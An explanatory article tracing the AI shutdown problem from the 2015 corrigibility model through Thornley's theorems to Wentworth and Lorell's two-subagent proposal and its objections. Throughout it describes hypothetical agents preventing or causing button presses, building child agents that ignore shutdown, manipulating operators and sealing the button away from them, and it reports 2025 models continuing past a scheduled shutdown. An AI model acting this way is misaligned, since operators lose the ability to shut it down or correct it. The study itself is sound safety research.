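# Wentworth and Lorell's subagent proposal for the AI shutdown problem, its critics and its later history

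## What problem was the proposal meant to solve?

The shutdown problem in AI safety is how to design a capable artificial agent that shuts down when its operators press a button, does not try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goal competently. Simpler designs had been failing for almost ten years when the researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell published an informal design, "A Shutdown Problem Proposal", in January 2024. Their AI consists of two subagents, goal-pursuing parts that must agree on what the AI does. One reasons as if the button will certainly be pressed, and the other as if it cannot be.

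Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues gave the problem its standard form in *Corrigibility* (2015). Their wider subject was corrigibility, an AI's disposition to accept correction by its operators, including being shut down or changed, without resisting or manipulating them. They used a shutdown button as a model simple enough to analyse mathematically, and did not expect anyone to fit a literal button to a real machine. Simple programs obey an off switch. The problem arises with agents intelligent enough to disable the shutdown code, talk the programmers out of using it, or build new agents that have no button.

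The usual model of a competent agent is the expected utility maximiser, which gives each outcome a number and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average. For almost any task, such an agent gets a higher average by staying switched on, so it has a reason to resist shutdown. Soares and colleagues wanted an agent without that incentive. They rejected the option of adding penalties for deceiving the programmers or blocking the button, because the agent would still gain from an unpressed button and would look for methods the penalties didn't cover.

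### The 2015 model

In the model the agent acts, the programmers then press the button or leave it alone, and the agent, having seen which, acts again. The programmers have a utility function for the ordinary task, u1, which may contain mistakes, and another that rewards shutting down, u2. They must combine the two into a single function U that meets five requirements:

1. U rewards shutting down after a press.
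2. U gives the agent no incentive to prevent the press.
3. U gives the agent no incentive to cause the press.
4. U rewards building other agents (child agents) only insofar as those agents also obey the button.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises u1.

Writing u2 is itself hard. An agent halfway through constructing a building might need days more work to leave the site safe. Soares and colleagues assumed a suitable u2 and admitted that this was unrealistic.

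The simplest combination applies u1 if the button stays unpressed and u2 if the programmers press it. Suppose that the task is worth 10 and the programmers will press the button with probability 50%. The agent can lower that probability to 10% or raise it to 90%, but doing either reduces the task's value to 9. If shutting down is worth 0, leaving the button alone has an expected value of 5, while preventing the press has 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. If shutting down is worth 20, leaving the button alone has an expected value of 15, while causing the press has 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9. The agent gains nothing from manipulation only when shutting down is worth between 7.75 and 10.25, and that range narrows toward 10 as manipulation takes less away from the task's value.

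Soares and colleagues proved the general version. An agent has reason to make some sacrifice to prevent the button press if its payoff from the press is too low, and to cause the press if the payoff is too high. Setting the payoff too high may be the worse mistake, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately do harm so that the programmers press it.

### Utility indifference

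In the toy example the programmers could just set the shutdown payoff to 10. In a longer run that number goes stale. An agent that wins a lottery can suddenly achieve more at its task, and from then on it gains by staying on. Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's four authors, had devised a technique called utility indifference, which keeps the two sides level by adding a correction to the shutdown payoff. In the version that the 2015 paper analyses, the correction for each possible first action is

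E[u1 | unpressed] − E[u2 | pressed],

where E stands for the expected value given that action. The agent then expects the same total whether or not the programmers press, and that total always equals E[u1 | unpressed]. So it will not sacrifice any of its task, however little, merely to change the chance of a press.

But u2 now has no effect on what the agent does before the press, so the agent doesn't meet the requirement about child agents. For example, the agent might write control software for heavy machinery. Software that halts the machines after a press takes slightly more effort to write than software that ignores the button. However low runaway machinery scores on u2, the correction cancels the loss, so the agent writes the software that ignores the button.

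The other failure is that the agent arranges to be shut down after bad luck, as though this prevented the bad luck. Suppose u1 is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent just watches the toss, the expected value is 5. If it instead builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so E[u1 | unpressed] rises to 10 and the agent builds the arm.

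Soares and colleagues thought that counterfactual reasoning might fix the coin-toss failure, because the agent would consider what its action causes, whereas the formula depends on what an unpressed button is evidence of. They saw less hope of fixing the problem with child agents, since the technique works by compensating the agent for its losses under shutdown. Armstrong's version avoids the coin-toss failure, but its agents act as if they held false beliefs and take bad gambles. The paper left the problem open.

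### Thornley's three theorems

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) made it hard to believe that finding a cleverer U would be enough. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher then at Oxford, had circulated earlier versions of his argument in 2023. He proved three theorems that cover more than expected utility maximisers. The theorems are about trajectories, which are whole histories of what the agent does and what happens around it, and lotteries, which are probability distributions over trajectories.

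In the First Theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent the press or try to cause it, and trying affects only the probability of a press. The agent will reliably choose to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and to cause it if it has the opposite preference. Whether it reliably tries to influence the button therefore depends on whether it has a preference either way.

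The Second Theorem suggests that a useful agent will usually care whether the shutdown button is pressed. If the agent has no preference between X and Y, then anything it prefers to X it also prefers to Y, and anything it ranks below X it also ranks below Y. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts and, among trajectories of the same length, prefers more discoveries to fewer. It has six short trajectories, with 0 to 5 discoveries, and six long ones with the same range. It can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs of one short and one long trajectory, so it will often care about the button.

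The Third Theorem suggests that patient agents will manipulate shutdown even when they must give something up to do so. Suppose a fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second time step than 50 at the first, and is indifferent between shutting down now and idling for one step before shutting down. It will give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown at the second step. The more patient an agent is, the more it will give up, and an agent without patience is of little use.

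| Condition | What it requires | Theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | The ranking of two lotteries does not depend on what else is on offer | All three |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z | All three |
| Backward Induction | The agent predicts what it would get or choose at the next step and values its present actions accordingly | First |
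| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | The attempt itself, apart from its results, does not matter to the agent | First |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between options that the agent ranks equally changes nothing | First |
| Better Chances | The agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X in place of Y | First |
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent | Second and Third |
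| Pareto Indifference | Trajectories with equal utility at every step and the same shutdown time rank equally | Third |
| Patience | The agent will sometimes accept less now for enough more later | Third |

An agent that never manipulates the button must violate at least one of these conditions. Thornley found none that a useful agent could clearly do without, but he singled out Completeness for further work. The First Theorem does not assume Completeness, and it does not apply to an agent that lacks a preference between a pressed and an unpressed button.

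An agent with incomplete preferences leaves some pairs of options unranked. This differs from indifference, because slightly improving one of two unranked options need not make it the preferred one. *The Shutdown Problem*, a separate paper by Thornley from February 2024 on incomplete preferences as a solution, gives the example of someone who cannot rank a career as an accountant against a career as a clown. If that person were indifferent, one extra dollar of salary would decide the choice, but for most people it would not.

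### A gap that the desired behaviour requires

In *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, Wentworth (2023) reached a similar conclusion from the agent's behaviour alone. Suppose the button stays unpressed in outcomes A1 and A2, A2 is better than A1, and the operators have pressed the button in outcome B. A useful agent will use resources to move from A1 to A2. If it is also safe, it will use none to move in either direction between B and A1 or between B and A2.

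No complete ranking fits this behaviour. The agent won't give anything up to move from A1 to B or from B to A1, so a complete ranking would have to rank them equally. By the same reasoning, it would have to rank A2 and B equally. Given transitivity, which Wentworth assumes, A1 and A2 would then rank equally too, yet the agent will give something up to move from one to the other. A standard expected utility maximiser always has a complete ranking, so it cannot behave as its operators want.

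The argument is about the agent's revealed preferences, which an observer can infer from what the agent will and won't spend resources on. It is not about what the agent computes internally.

### From "Why Subagents?" to "Why Not Subagents?"

Wentworth had not earlier seen such gaps as a flaw in an agent. In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth (2019) described someone who won't trade pepperoni pizza for mushroom, or mushroom for pepperoni. No utility function over toppings captures these preferences, yet nobody can drain money from such a person. Wentworth showed that the person behaves like a committee in which one member wants pepperoni, another wants mushroom, and any trade needs the consent of both. Any consistent set of incomplete preferences over finitely many options can be represented by such a committee. A committee with one member for worlds where the shutdown button is pressed and one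 for worlds where it isn't would have the gap that the shutdown problem calls for.

Soares (2023), in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, reconstructed the conversation that cast doubt on this view. Alice and Bob trade in peppers and mushrooms, and each can veto a deal. One offer takes 1 pepper from Alice and gives Bob 2 mushrooms. Another gives Alice 3 peppers and takes 2 mushrooms from Bob. If they consider the offers separately, Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second. If they accept both and Alice gives Bob a pepper, each ends up one pepper richer. They can also reach such agreements without a side payment. Suppose chance will decide which of them is offered a million dollars at a cost of one dollar to the other. They can agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes. Soares's point was that capable parties will find such arrangements. In the dialogue,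 Wentworth calls this "something of an update for me", and the real Wentworth told Soares that the dialogue had not importantly misrepresented him.

In "Why Not Subagents?" (June 2023), Wentworth and Lorell applied the point to incomplete preferences generally, arguing that subagents able to commit in advance will make contracts that fill in the missing rankings. This is a problem for shutdown because the contracts can involve manipulating the button. Suppose that, without interference, there is a 50% chance of B, a 30% chance of A1 and a 20% chance of A2. The subagents agree to cause the button press in some of the worlds headed for A1, and to prevent it in an equal share of the worlds headed for B, steering those towards A2.

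| | B (pressed) | A1 (unpressed) | A2 (unpressed, better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With no contract | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| After moving 10 points from A1 to B | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| After moving 10 points from B to A2 | 50% | 20% | 30% |

Neither subagent has a reason to veto the contract, because the one for pressed worlds has lost nothing and the one for unpressed worlds has gained. The overall chance of a press is still 50%, so an audit that only counted presses would not detect the contract. But in cases totaling 20 percentage points of probability, the AI has overridden its operators, pressing the button where they would not have and stopping them where they would. A commenter on Wentworth's post asked why this matters if the total stays the same, and was told in the thread that the button exists so that people can choose when to press it. Like the mechanical arm in the coin toss, the contract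 puts the press where the agent's prospects are poor.

Wentworth took the term "trammelling" from the philosopher Sami Petersen. Trammelling is the process by which an agent with incomplete preferences comes to act as if it had ranked the unranked options.

### Does the contract depend on the decision rule?

Thornley and Petersen replied that it does. The committee in "Why Not Subagents?" follows a short-sighted veto rule, under which it looks one step ahead and leaves its current position only for something it prefers. If it holds A1 and can trade first to B and then from B to A2, it declines the first trade because it does not prefer B to A1. A contract is attractive because the committee would otherwise keep A1 when it could have had A2.

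In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Petersen proposed Dynamic Strong Maximality, a rule for agents that plan ahead. The agent compares whole plans, rejects any it ranks below another available plan, and may follow any that remain, provided it never settles for something worse than a plan it could have had earlier. In the example, it rejects A1 because A2 is available and better, and may end with either A2 or B. Petersen proved that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, and that its preferences need not become complete. He argued that trammelling does not occur if the agent knows the structure of the choices ahead, and he proved limits on how far it can go if unforeseen choices arise. Wentworth had objected to Thornley that small examples leave out most of the trades a large world offers. Petersen answered that his results hold for decision trees of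 any size.

Wentworth was not satisfied. As he understood the rule, the agent picks a plan at the outset and then behaves as if its preferences were complete, so all the trammelling happens at time zero. In the shutdown case, the agent might pick a plan that guarantees the button is pressed, or one that guarantees it is not, and stick to it against the operators' wishes. A commenter raised the same worry with a version of the example above, in which an agent that starts from A1 and rejects it must take B first, even though it may not rank B above A1. Petersen replied that neither final outcome had become compulsory, so the agent had no reason to shift probability from one to the other. This answers the charge that the agent's preferences have become complete, but it does less to address the concern of the operators, who object to the detour through the button whatever the agent's final ranking.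 Petersen agreed that his rule alone was not enough for safe shutdown, and relied on Thornley's further requirements for the rest.

The main one is Timestep Dominance. It requires the agent to prefer one option to another if, for every possible shutdown time, that option gives at least as much expected utility given shutdown at that time, and for some times gives more. For example, the agent might lose 1 unit of utility now by blocking the button, and gain 2 more at the next step if still running. Leaving the button alone is then 1 unit better for any given shutdown time, so the agent leaves it alone. In the comments on Wentworth's post, Thornley argued that trammelling cannot undo this, because it turns gaps into preferences but does not reverse existing preferences. He added that the thinking was new and that he was not yet confident in it.

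The argument assumes that resistance always uses up resources, and a commenter listed cases where it might not. An AI could seize the button using computing time that would otherwise sit idle. Lying to the operators can take fewer resources than collecting true data. A neglected button may break on its own. The same commenter noted that a small loss would stop the contract from being a clear improvement without making it clearly worse. In the table above, the contract would leave B slightly poorer but still raise the share of A2 among the unpressed worlds. Neither option would then dominate the other, so Timestep Dominance would not settle the choice.

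Wentworth replied by returning to revealed preferences. Thornley and Petersen can choose a decision rule and a set of preferences as incomplete as they like, but an observer may still see the resulting agent give something up to move the button. Wentworth wrote that a new decision rule therefore does not automatically avoid the obstacle, and that someone has to show that the preferences remain incomplete in the agent's behaviour. Petersen maintained that they would. Wentworth was fairly optimistic but still unsure, and asked for a worked example in which the agent has chances to switch from A1 to B and from B to A2, and can commit in advance, randomly if necessary.

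That question was still open when Wentworth and Lorell published their design in January 2024, but Wentworth already had a hunch about how to approach it. Trammelling works by causing switches between outcomes where the shutdown button is pressed and outcomes where it isn't. He wanted an agent that would not cause such switches, even when the overall frequency of each outcome stayed the same.

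## How does the proposal work?

In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, Wentworth and Lorell looked for an agent that would overcome the obstacles Soares and colleagues described in 2015, in roughly the same toy model. They did not try to solve the whole shutdown problem. The agent should respond to the shutdown button, have no incentive to manipulate it, and build only child agents that meet these same requirements, including the one on building child agents. They believed that Soares and colleagues had found this combination the hardest to achieve. They kept the design informal and simple, hoping that others would extend it and find the next problems.

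As in the 2015 model, the AI acts once before the operators' decision and once after it. A single action can cover a lot of activity, such as launching several child agents. Wentworth and Lorell assume that someone has already written u1 and u2, and that the subagents are ideal reasoners that can negotiate and make binding contracts. If the subagents fail to agree, the AI takes a default action. The default must not be the best outcome for either subagent, because a subagent that liked it best would veto everything else.

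### Two subagents with different buttons

The task subagent pursues u1 and the shutdown subagent pursues u2. Each can veto any action at either step, and each has its own way of calculating what an action is worth:

- The task subagent maximises E[u1 | do(button = unpressed), observations].
- The shutdown subagent maximises E[u2 | do(button = pressed), observations].

The do-operator, from Judea Pearl's work on causality, sets a variable to a value in a causal model and cuts the variable's links to its causes. This is different from learning that the variable has that value. A falling barometer needle is a reason to expect a storm, but not if someone is pushing the needle down with a finger, because the finger has replaced air pressure as the cause of the reading. Similarly, do(button = pressed) cuts the button's links to the operators' decision, the wiring and anything else that could cause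 or prevent a press. The button's effects remain in the model, so an obedient child agent still shuts down.

The task subagent therefore plans as if the button will stay unpressed, and the shutdown subagent as if it will be pressed, whatever anyone does. One of them will turn out to be wrong, and a commenter asked how a subagent could keep working in a world that contradicts its model. Someone replied that the subagents only act as though the altered model were true. They use the do-operator to plan, as does any agent that chooses actions by their causal effects. The person who replied admitted that they had not worked out the full answer for this design.

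### A bet on the button

Suppose Ann is sure that it will rain tomorrow, Ben is sure that it won't, and they share a car. Both will gladly agree that Ann gets the car if it rains and Ben gets it if it doesn't, because each expects to have the car all day.

Wentworth and Lorell claim that the subagents will make the same kind of bet, staking all their influence over the AI. The shutdown subagent takes full control at the second step if the operators press the button, and the task subagent takes it if they don't. Suppose that without a bet they would compromise on a second action worth 6 to each, while each one's favourite action is worth 10 to it. Each subagent then expects 10 from betting instead of 6. If they bet, the AI will shut down after a press and pursue u1 otherwise, which is what the operators want.

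Two papers on machines that serve several people support this reasoning. Both concern Pareto-optimal policies, where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. According to *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), if the people have different beliefs, such a policy must change the priority it gives each person over time, in proportion to how well that person's beliefs predicted what the machine observes. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) interprets this as settling a bet. The task subagent assigns zero probability to the button being pressed, so by this rule its priority falls to zero as soon as the button is pressed.

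The rule also helps answer a question from the discussion thread about whether the subagents could be 99.99% sure instead of certain. If they started with equal priority, the loser of the bet would keep about 0.01% of the influence, which would matter little unless the loser had something enormous at stake.

### What the subagents will accept

The bet settles the AI's second action. For the first action, Wentworth and Lorell claim that the AI will do only what both subagents expect to be at least as good as the default. This is meant to keep the option of shutting down open. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how the claim works:

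| First action | Expected u1, with the button set to unpressed | Expected u2, with the button set to pressed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0 | 0 | Happens if the subagents disagree |
| Build a child agent that ignores the button | 10 | −5 | The shutdown subagent vetoes it |
| Build a child agent that obeys the button | 9 | 3 | Both accept it |
| Build the obedient child agent and block the button, at some expense | 8 | 3 | Both prefer it to the default, but the blocking gains nothing |

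An agent with utility indifference would build the child that ignores the button, since the correction to its shutdown payoff would make up for the loss in u2. In the new design, nothing compensates the shutdown subagent for that loss, so it vetoes the child. It would not veto a child that cares only about u1, provided that building the child left u2 at least as high as the default would.

The remaining claim is that the AI will not try to influence the button. A simple maximiser, whose utility is u1 if the button is not pressed and u2 if it is, would block the button here for the same reason as in the 2015 model. If blocking cut the chance of a press from 50% to 10%, the maximiser's expected value would rise from 6 to 7.5.

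Neither subagent sees this gain. The task subagent evaluates plans with the button already set to unpressed, so blocking the press would lose it 1 unit of u1 with no benefit. The shutdown subagent expects the press regardless and gets 3 in both cases. The vetoes alone would not prevent the blocking, because both subagents still prefer (8, 3) to the default. The subagents avoid blocking the press because they can agree on (9, 3) instead.

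Wentworth and Lorell were less confident in this claim than in the other two. They thought the AI might still gain a reason to manipulate the button, for example if it made bets with an outside agent that predicts in the ordinary way whether the button will be pressed.

Even if the claim holds, it covers only manipulation that uses resources. If blocking the button used none, the last row of the table would also read (9, 3), and both subagents would be indifferent between the two actions. Manipulation can also be a side effect. Suppose the cheapest site for a new factory lies across the button's cable, and building there raises u1 to 9.5. The task subagent will want that site, and the shutdown subagent will not object. A commenter asked whether the shutdown subagent would veto removing the button, and the reply confirmed that it would not. Its veto keeps the child agents obedient, but the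 button is safe only as long as the task subagent has no reason to interfere with it.

### Why the do-operator matters

Another commenter thought the subagents would manipulate the button after all. Suppose someone has entered the AI in a lottery for paperclips. If the AI wins, it gets a great many paperclips and becomes harder to shut down. The commenter assigned values to three equally likely cases. In the first the operators press the button, and in the second they don't; both are worth 0 to each subagent. In the third the AI controls the button, which is worth 6 to the task subagent and −6 to the shutdown subagent. The subagents must agree in advance what the AI will do with the button in the third case.

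The answer depends on how the subagents calculate expectations. With ordinary conditioning, the task subagent averages over the cases where the button ends up unpressed, and the shutdown subagent over those where it ends up pressed. If the AI plans to press the button when it has control, the task subagent's average contains only the case where the operators don't press, and comes to 0. The shutdown subagent's average is (0 − 6)/2 = −3. If the AI plans to leave the button unpressed, the task subagent's average rises to (0 + 6)/2 = 3 and the shutdown subagent's to 0. Both subagents favour the second plan because it moves the case where the AI has control from the shutdown subagent's average to the task subagent's, even though that case is worth the same to each of them under either plan.

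With the do-operator, each subagent sets the button to its own value in all three cases and averages its payoffs over them. If the payoffs depend on the case and not on the button, then under every plan the task subagent gets (0 + 0 + 6)/3 = 2 and the shutdown subagent gets −2.

| Plan for when the AI controls the button | Task subagent, conditioning | Shutdown subagent, conditioning | Task subagent, do | Shutdown subagent, do |
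|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press it | 0 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| Leave it unpressed | 3 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

The commenter agreed that the argument had assumed conditioning, and could see no flaw of this kind in the version with the do-operator.

Conditioning on the button can also turn it into an "outcome pump", a device that seems to make good luck more likely. One example is the mechanical arm of 2015, which presses the button if a coin lands tails. Fixing the odds of a press does not prevent this. *Utility indifference*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, describes an AI that treats the probability of a press as fixed at 25% but still conditions on the button. This AI would buy a lottery ticket and commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses. The ticket has won in every future where the button stays unpressed, so the AI acts as if it had a 75% chance of winning. If an asteroid were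 99% likely to hit the Earth, the AI could commit to pressing the button if the asteroid hits, and act as if the risk had fallen to 25%.

A commenter suspected that Wentworth and Lorell's design had the same fault, since its task subagent treats a press as impossible. But an outcome pump needs a mechanism that causes the press, and the do-operator removes every such mechanism from the subagent's model. In the coin toss, the task subagent expects 5 whether or not the AI builds the arm, because setting the button gives it no information about the coin. According to Arbital, Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor had already used the do-operator for this purpose.

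A likely drawback, acknowledged in the reply to the commenter, is that agents that choose by causal effects can go wrong when someone else has predicted or simulated them, as in Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. Setting the real button's value does not change the button in a simulation. The suggested remedy was to set the simulated buttons as well.

### Why the old contract fails

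Applied to shutdown, the contract from *Why Not Subagents?* makes the AI cause some button presses and prevent an equal number of others. The argument for the contract assumed that both subagents have the same beliefs about future trades. Wentworth and Lorell pointed out that differing beliefs would allow bets and insurance, and suggested that these might make the argument work again. The shutdown design relies on such a bet to protect the button from manipulation.

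A commenter asked why the subagents wouldn't sign the old contract anyway. The answer in the thread was that they bet on the button first. Each subagent believes it gives up nothing by making the bet, so they will certainly make it, and any later deal has to look good to both of them once the bet is in place. The old contract doesn't, because it would have the AI turn some pressed worlds into better unpressed ones, and the task subagent doesn't expect any pressed worlds. The shutdown subagent likewise doesn't expect any unpressed worlds that the AI could turn into pressed ones. Both would be spending resources on changes they consider impossible.

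This assumes that the subagents find the bet before they commit to anything else. The commenter pointed out that subagents with limited reasoning might find a manipulative deal first and stick to it until they found a better one. One suggestion was to give the AI a hint, in plain English, to consider betting everything on the button. The reply was that such limits hardly matter once a mind is capable enough. For example, a brain the size of Jupiter would predict the behaviour of a gas little better than anyone who knows the standard statistical formula, because chaos wipes out the rest of the information. But the gas example is about how well an agent can predict, while the commenter was worried about the order in which subagents discover deals. The reply also gives little reassurance about an AI that is not yet that capable.

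Wentworth and Lorell did not say which of Thornley's conditions their design violates. The most likely one is Backward Induction, because neither subagent evaluates its actions using a realistic prediction of how they affect the button.

### Does the whole AI maximise expected utility?

Wentworth thought that it might. If the argument of *Why Not Subagents?* extends to this design, the subagents should combine into an expected utility maximiser of some sort. But the probability it assigns to a press would mostly reflect how much bargaining power each subagent has. If the task subagent has 80% of the power, the AI might choose the action with the highest value of

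0.8 × E[u1 | do(button = unpressed)] + 0.2 × E[u2 | do(button = pressed)].

In the earlier example, the obedient child scores 7.8, and the child that ignores the button scores 7. An observer could mistake this AI for one that believes a press is 20% likely, even if the operators were almost certain to press the button. In a similar reading of *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, the weights are prior beliefs about an invented variable that determines both how the world works and which utility function is right.

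This is consistent with the argument in *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* that no standard expected utility maximiser behaves as its operators want. The combined AI isn't a standard maximiser, because its estimate of how likely the button is to be pressed stays the same whatever action it considers, whereas a standard maximiser changes that estimate when it considers blocking the button.

Wentworth and Lorell would probably give the task subagent most of the bargaining power, so that the operators can see what the AI does when it mostly pursues u1. In the example, this exposes a weakness in the veto, because ideal reasoners can also agree to choose at random. Suppose the AI builds the child that ignores the button with probability 37.5% and the obedient child otherwise. Expected u2 is then 0.375 × (−5) + 0.625 × 3 = 0, exactly as good as the default, while expected u1 rises from 9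 to 9.375. A task subagent with nearly all the power could get the shutdown subagent to accept almost these odds. The AI would then have a more than one-in-three chance of building a child that ignores the button.

Another commenter argued that the combined AI violates the independence axiom, one of the standard conditions for expected utility. The axiom requires that an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a given chance of X to the same chance of Y when the rest of the gamble is identical, so a gamble between two outcomes can never be better than both of them. The commenter thought this AI would rather leave the button to chance than be certain of either result, because both subagents can expect to win only when the button is uncertain.

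Wentworth replied that this was not obvious, because the choice between chance and certainty would be one of many things under negotiation, and the subagents might accept certainty in return for concessions elsewhere. The do-operator gives another reason for doubt. Even if an action made the press certain, the task subagent would value the action with the button set to unpressed. It would therefore count no loss from making the press certain and have no reason to prefer a gamble.

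### More than one chance to press

The design so far allows for a single press. One commenter described how it could fail over several rounds. The task subagent proposes that if the button is still unpressed after the first round, the AI will pursue u1 permanently. The shutdown subagent agrees because it is sure the button will be pressed in the first round. If that round passes without a press, the AI has no further use for the button and will eventually have a reason to destroy it.

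Wentworth and Lorell's extension has one subagent for each time at which the operators could first press the button, and one for the possibility that they never do:

- The subagent for "never" maximises E[u1 | do(button = unpressed at all times), observations].
- The subagent for time T maximises E[u2 | do(button = unpressed before T, pressed at T), observations].

With three possible press times, there are four subagents. If the first time passes without a press, the subagent for that time has lost its bet, but those for the second and third times can still veto building child agents that ignore a later press, if that would leave them worse off than the default. If the operators press at the second time, the subagent for that time takes control and the AI shuts down. Wentworth and Lorell expected their original arguments and the original weaknesses to apply to this version too.

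They also suggested using the method for other kinds of instruction, with one subagent for each sequence of instructions the operators might give. The number of subagents then grows much faster. Ten yes-or-no instructions require 1,024 subagents, while ten possible press times require only 11. A commenter objected that with so many subagents, even a small chance of each one vetoing an action makes a veto almost certain. If each had an independent 1% chance of vetoing an action, 11 subagents would block it about 10% of the time, and 1,024 would block it almost every time. The commenter concluded that the method would not extend to controlling an AI in detail, but thought it was a plausible solution to the shutdown problem.

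## Which objections hold?

Readers' objections to the design concern either the false certainty on which each subagent acts or the bargaining between the subagents.

### Losing bets

A real button goes down because an operator presses it, but both subagents plan as if the operators had no effect on the button. A commenter on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* pointed out that anyone who knows better can take the AI's money. Suppose a bookmaker sells a ticket that pays $1 if the button's state differs from the one the operators chose, and the operators are 50% likely to choose to press it. The task subagent plans as if the button were set to unpressed, so it expects a mismatch whenever the operators choose to press, and values the ticket at 50 cents. The shutdown subagent plans as if the button were set to pressed, so it expects a mismatch whenever they choose not to press, and also values the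 ticket at 50 cents. If both subagents have a use for money, they will agree to pay 30 cents for the ticket. The button always ends up in the state the operators chose, so the ticket never pays out, and the bookmaker can sell them another.

Wentworth conceded this. He didn't think it ruled out the design, because a corrigible agent will probably be inefficient in some ways, but he had no argument that this particular inefficiency was necessary. The first fix he would try is a third subagent that uses the unaltered model of the world and cares only about making money from the AI's internal bets, not about what the AI does. It would know that the ticket is worthless and could offer the same one for a cent, so the other two subagents would stop buying from the bookmaker.

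Wentworth did not know whether the third subagent would bring back the incentive to manipulate the button. It might, because a trader with a realistic model can see that the AI's actions affect the button, and so any bet on it. The other two subagents think that interfering with the button changes nothing, so they will do it for anyone who makes up their loss. In the earlier example, the task subagent loses 1 unit of u1 if the button is blocked and the shutdown subagent loses nothing, so a trader who has bet against a press needs to offer only slightly more than 1 unit. An outsider could make the same offer, so the AI might block its own button even without the third subagent.

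### When the button seems broken

An earlier post, *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, found the same tendency to take bad bets in a related design by Jessica Taylor. In that design, a hidden mechanism has a tiny probability of holding the button up and the same probability of pushing it down. Otherwise the button works normally. The AI's utility function counts only the two rare cases. Nothing the AI does to the button matters in those cases, so the AI has no reason to interfere with it.

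The post's other problem is more serious. If the button is stuck, operators who want the AI off will press it, see nothing happen and try something else, such as a bomb. An AI that plans for a stuck button therefore has a reason to stop them from trying. The post considered telling people not to use bombs when the button fails, but dismissed this as brittle and unrealistic.

In Wentworth and Lorell's design, the task subagent plans as if the button were stuck. Suppose the operators are 50% likely to want the AI off, and would cut the power if the button did nothing. Finishing the task is worth 10 and losing power is worth 0, so the task subagent expects 5. If it can spend 1 unit on persuading the operators never to want a shutdown, it expects 9. The shutdown subagent thinks the AI will shut down anyway, so it will object only if its utility function, u2, counts manipulating people as a loss.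 But the real button works, and operators who no longer want a shutdown won't press it. The AI has then spent resources on manipulating the people who decide whether to press the button, which Wentworth and Lorell wanted to rule out. The do-operator causes this problem, which their post does not discuss.

Arbital reports a similar suspicion about Olah and Taylor's version, that the agent might misbehave because it gives little or no probability to the actual world, where the button is correlated with other things.

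### How much competence can the AI lose?

One commenter thought that bad bets alone disqualified the design, because a solution to the shutdown problem shouldn't make the AI worse at its job. The fifth requirement that Soares and colleagues set in 2015, that the agent otherwise maximise u1, supports this objection if read strictly. They also counted bad gambles against Armstrong's version of utility indifference.

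They also noticed that the fifth requirement conflicts with the fourth, and did not know how much an agent should do to make its child agents obey the button. "At all costs" would be a bad answer, since the agent might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Some loss of competence is therefore part of the problem, and Thornley asks only that the agent pursue its goals competently. The bookmaker's tickets are harder to excuse, because they don't make the AI any safer and it can go on losing money until it has none left.

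In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem generally reduce performance a lot, and that whether to accept that loss depends on how strongly AIs would resist shutdown. In one experiment that Thorstad discusses, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 kept solving problems past a scheduled shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up on three models, clearer instructions eliminated the resistance. These results come from 2025 language models that received an ambiguous request. They are weaker evidence about the ideal maximisers in the toy model, which resist because shutdown lowers their expected utility, not because they have misunderstood.

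Thornley's more practical worry was that it may be hard to keep a subagent so badly mistaken about the button, and that the mistake might spread to its other beliefs. Wentworth agreed. The defence that the subagents only act as though the altered model were true weakens this objection, because a subagent could keep accurate beliefs and change the button's value only while planning. It could then also tell the operators how likely a press is, whereas subagents that really held the false beliefs would answer 0% and 100%. But the AI would still lose money on tickets, because it would use the false value when planning what to buy. Nobody has shown how to stop a capable AI from noticing the false assumption and overriding it.

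### The wire and the vault

The AI learns the button's state through a signal, and one commenter argued that the subagents would tamper with it because they are certain about the button's state but not about what the signal will report. The reply was that both subagents want the signal to be accurate. If it misreports the button's state 5% of the time, each subagent expects to lose control 5% of the time as a result, so both will use resources to improve it.

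The commenter had anticipated that the designers might change the definition and set the signal inside the AI instead of the physical button. The subagents would then be sure that the signal will come whatever happens, so the AI would have no reason to copy the part that receives it when copying itself. The operators' button would do nothing to the copies. The reply was that copying is harmless as long as the copies respect the signal, but this assumes that they can still receive it. The objection therefore holds if the designers apply the do-operator to a later step in the causal chain, but not if they apply it to the physical button itself. Wentworth and Lorell admitted they had no way to ensure that the subagents' idea of a pressed button matches the operators', or that it will still match after the AI has learned more about the world.

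Setting the physical button does not protect the operators' ability to press it. The commenter who raised the paperclip lottery pointed out that both subagents have bet everything on a button that they expect to move by itself, so they badly want an accurate reading of it. That gives them a reason to protect the wire, but also a reason to keep the operators out, since people can only get in the way, by cutting wires or blocking the camera. Both subagents might therefore like to lock the button in a vault full of sensors, with no humans inside.

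Wentworth and Lorell conceded in their post that nothing in the design makes the AI keep the button working or the operators alive, and that it wouldn't particularly care if its work happened to kill them. By contrast, Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible agent to repair a broken shutdown button, or at least report the fault. A u2 that penalised deaths would give the shutdown subagent a reason to veto a lethal plan, but the subagent might still allow the vault, which needn't hurt anyone.

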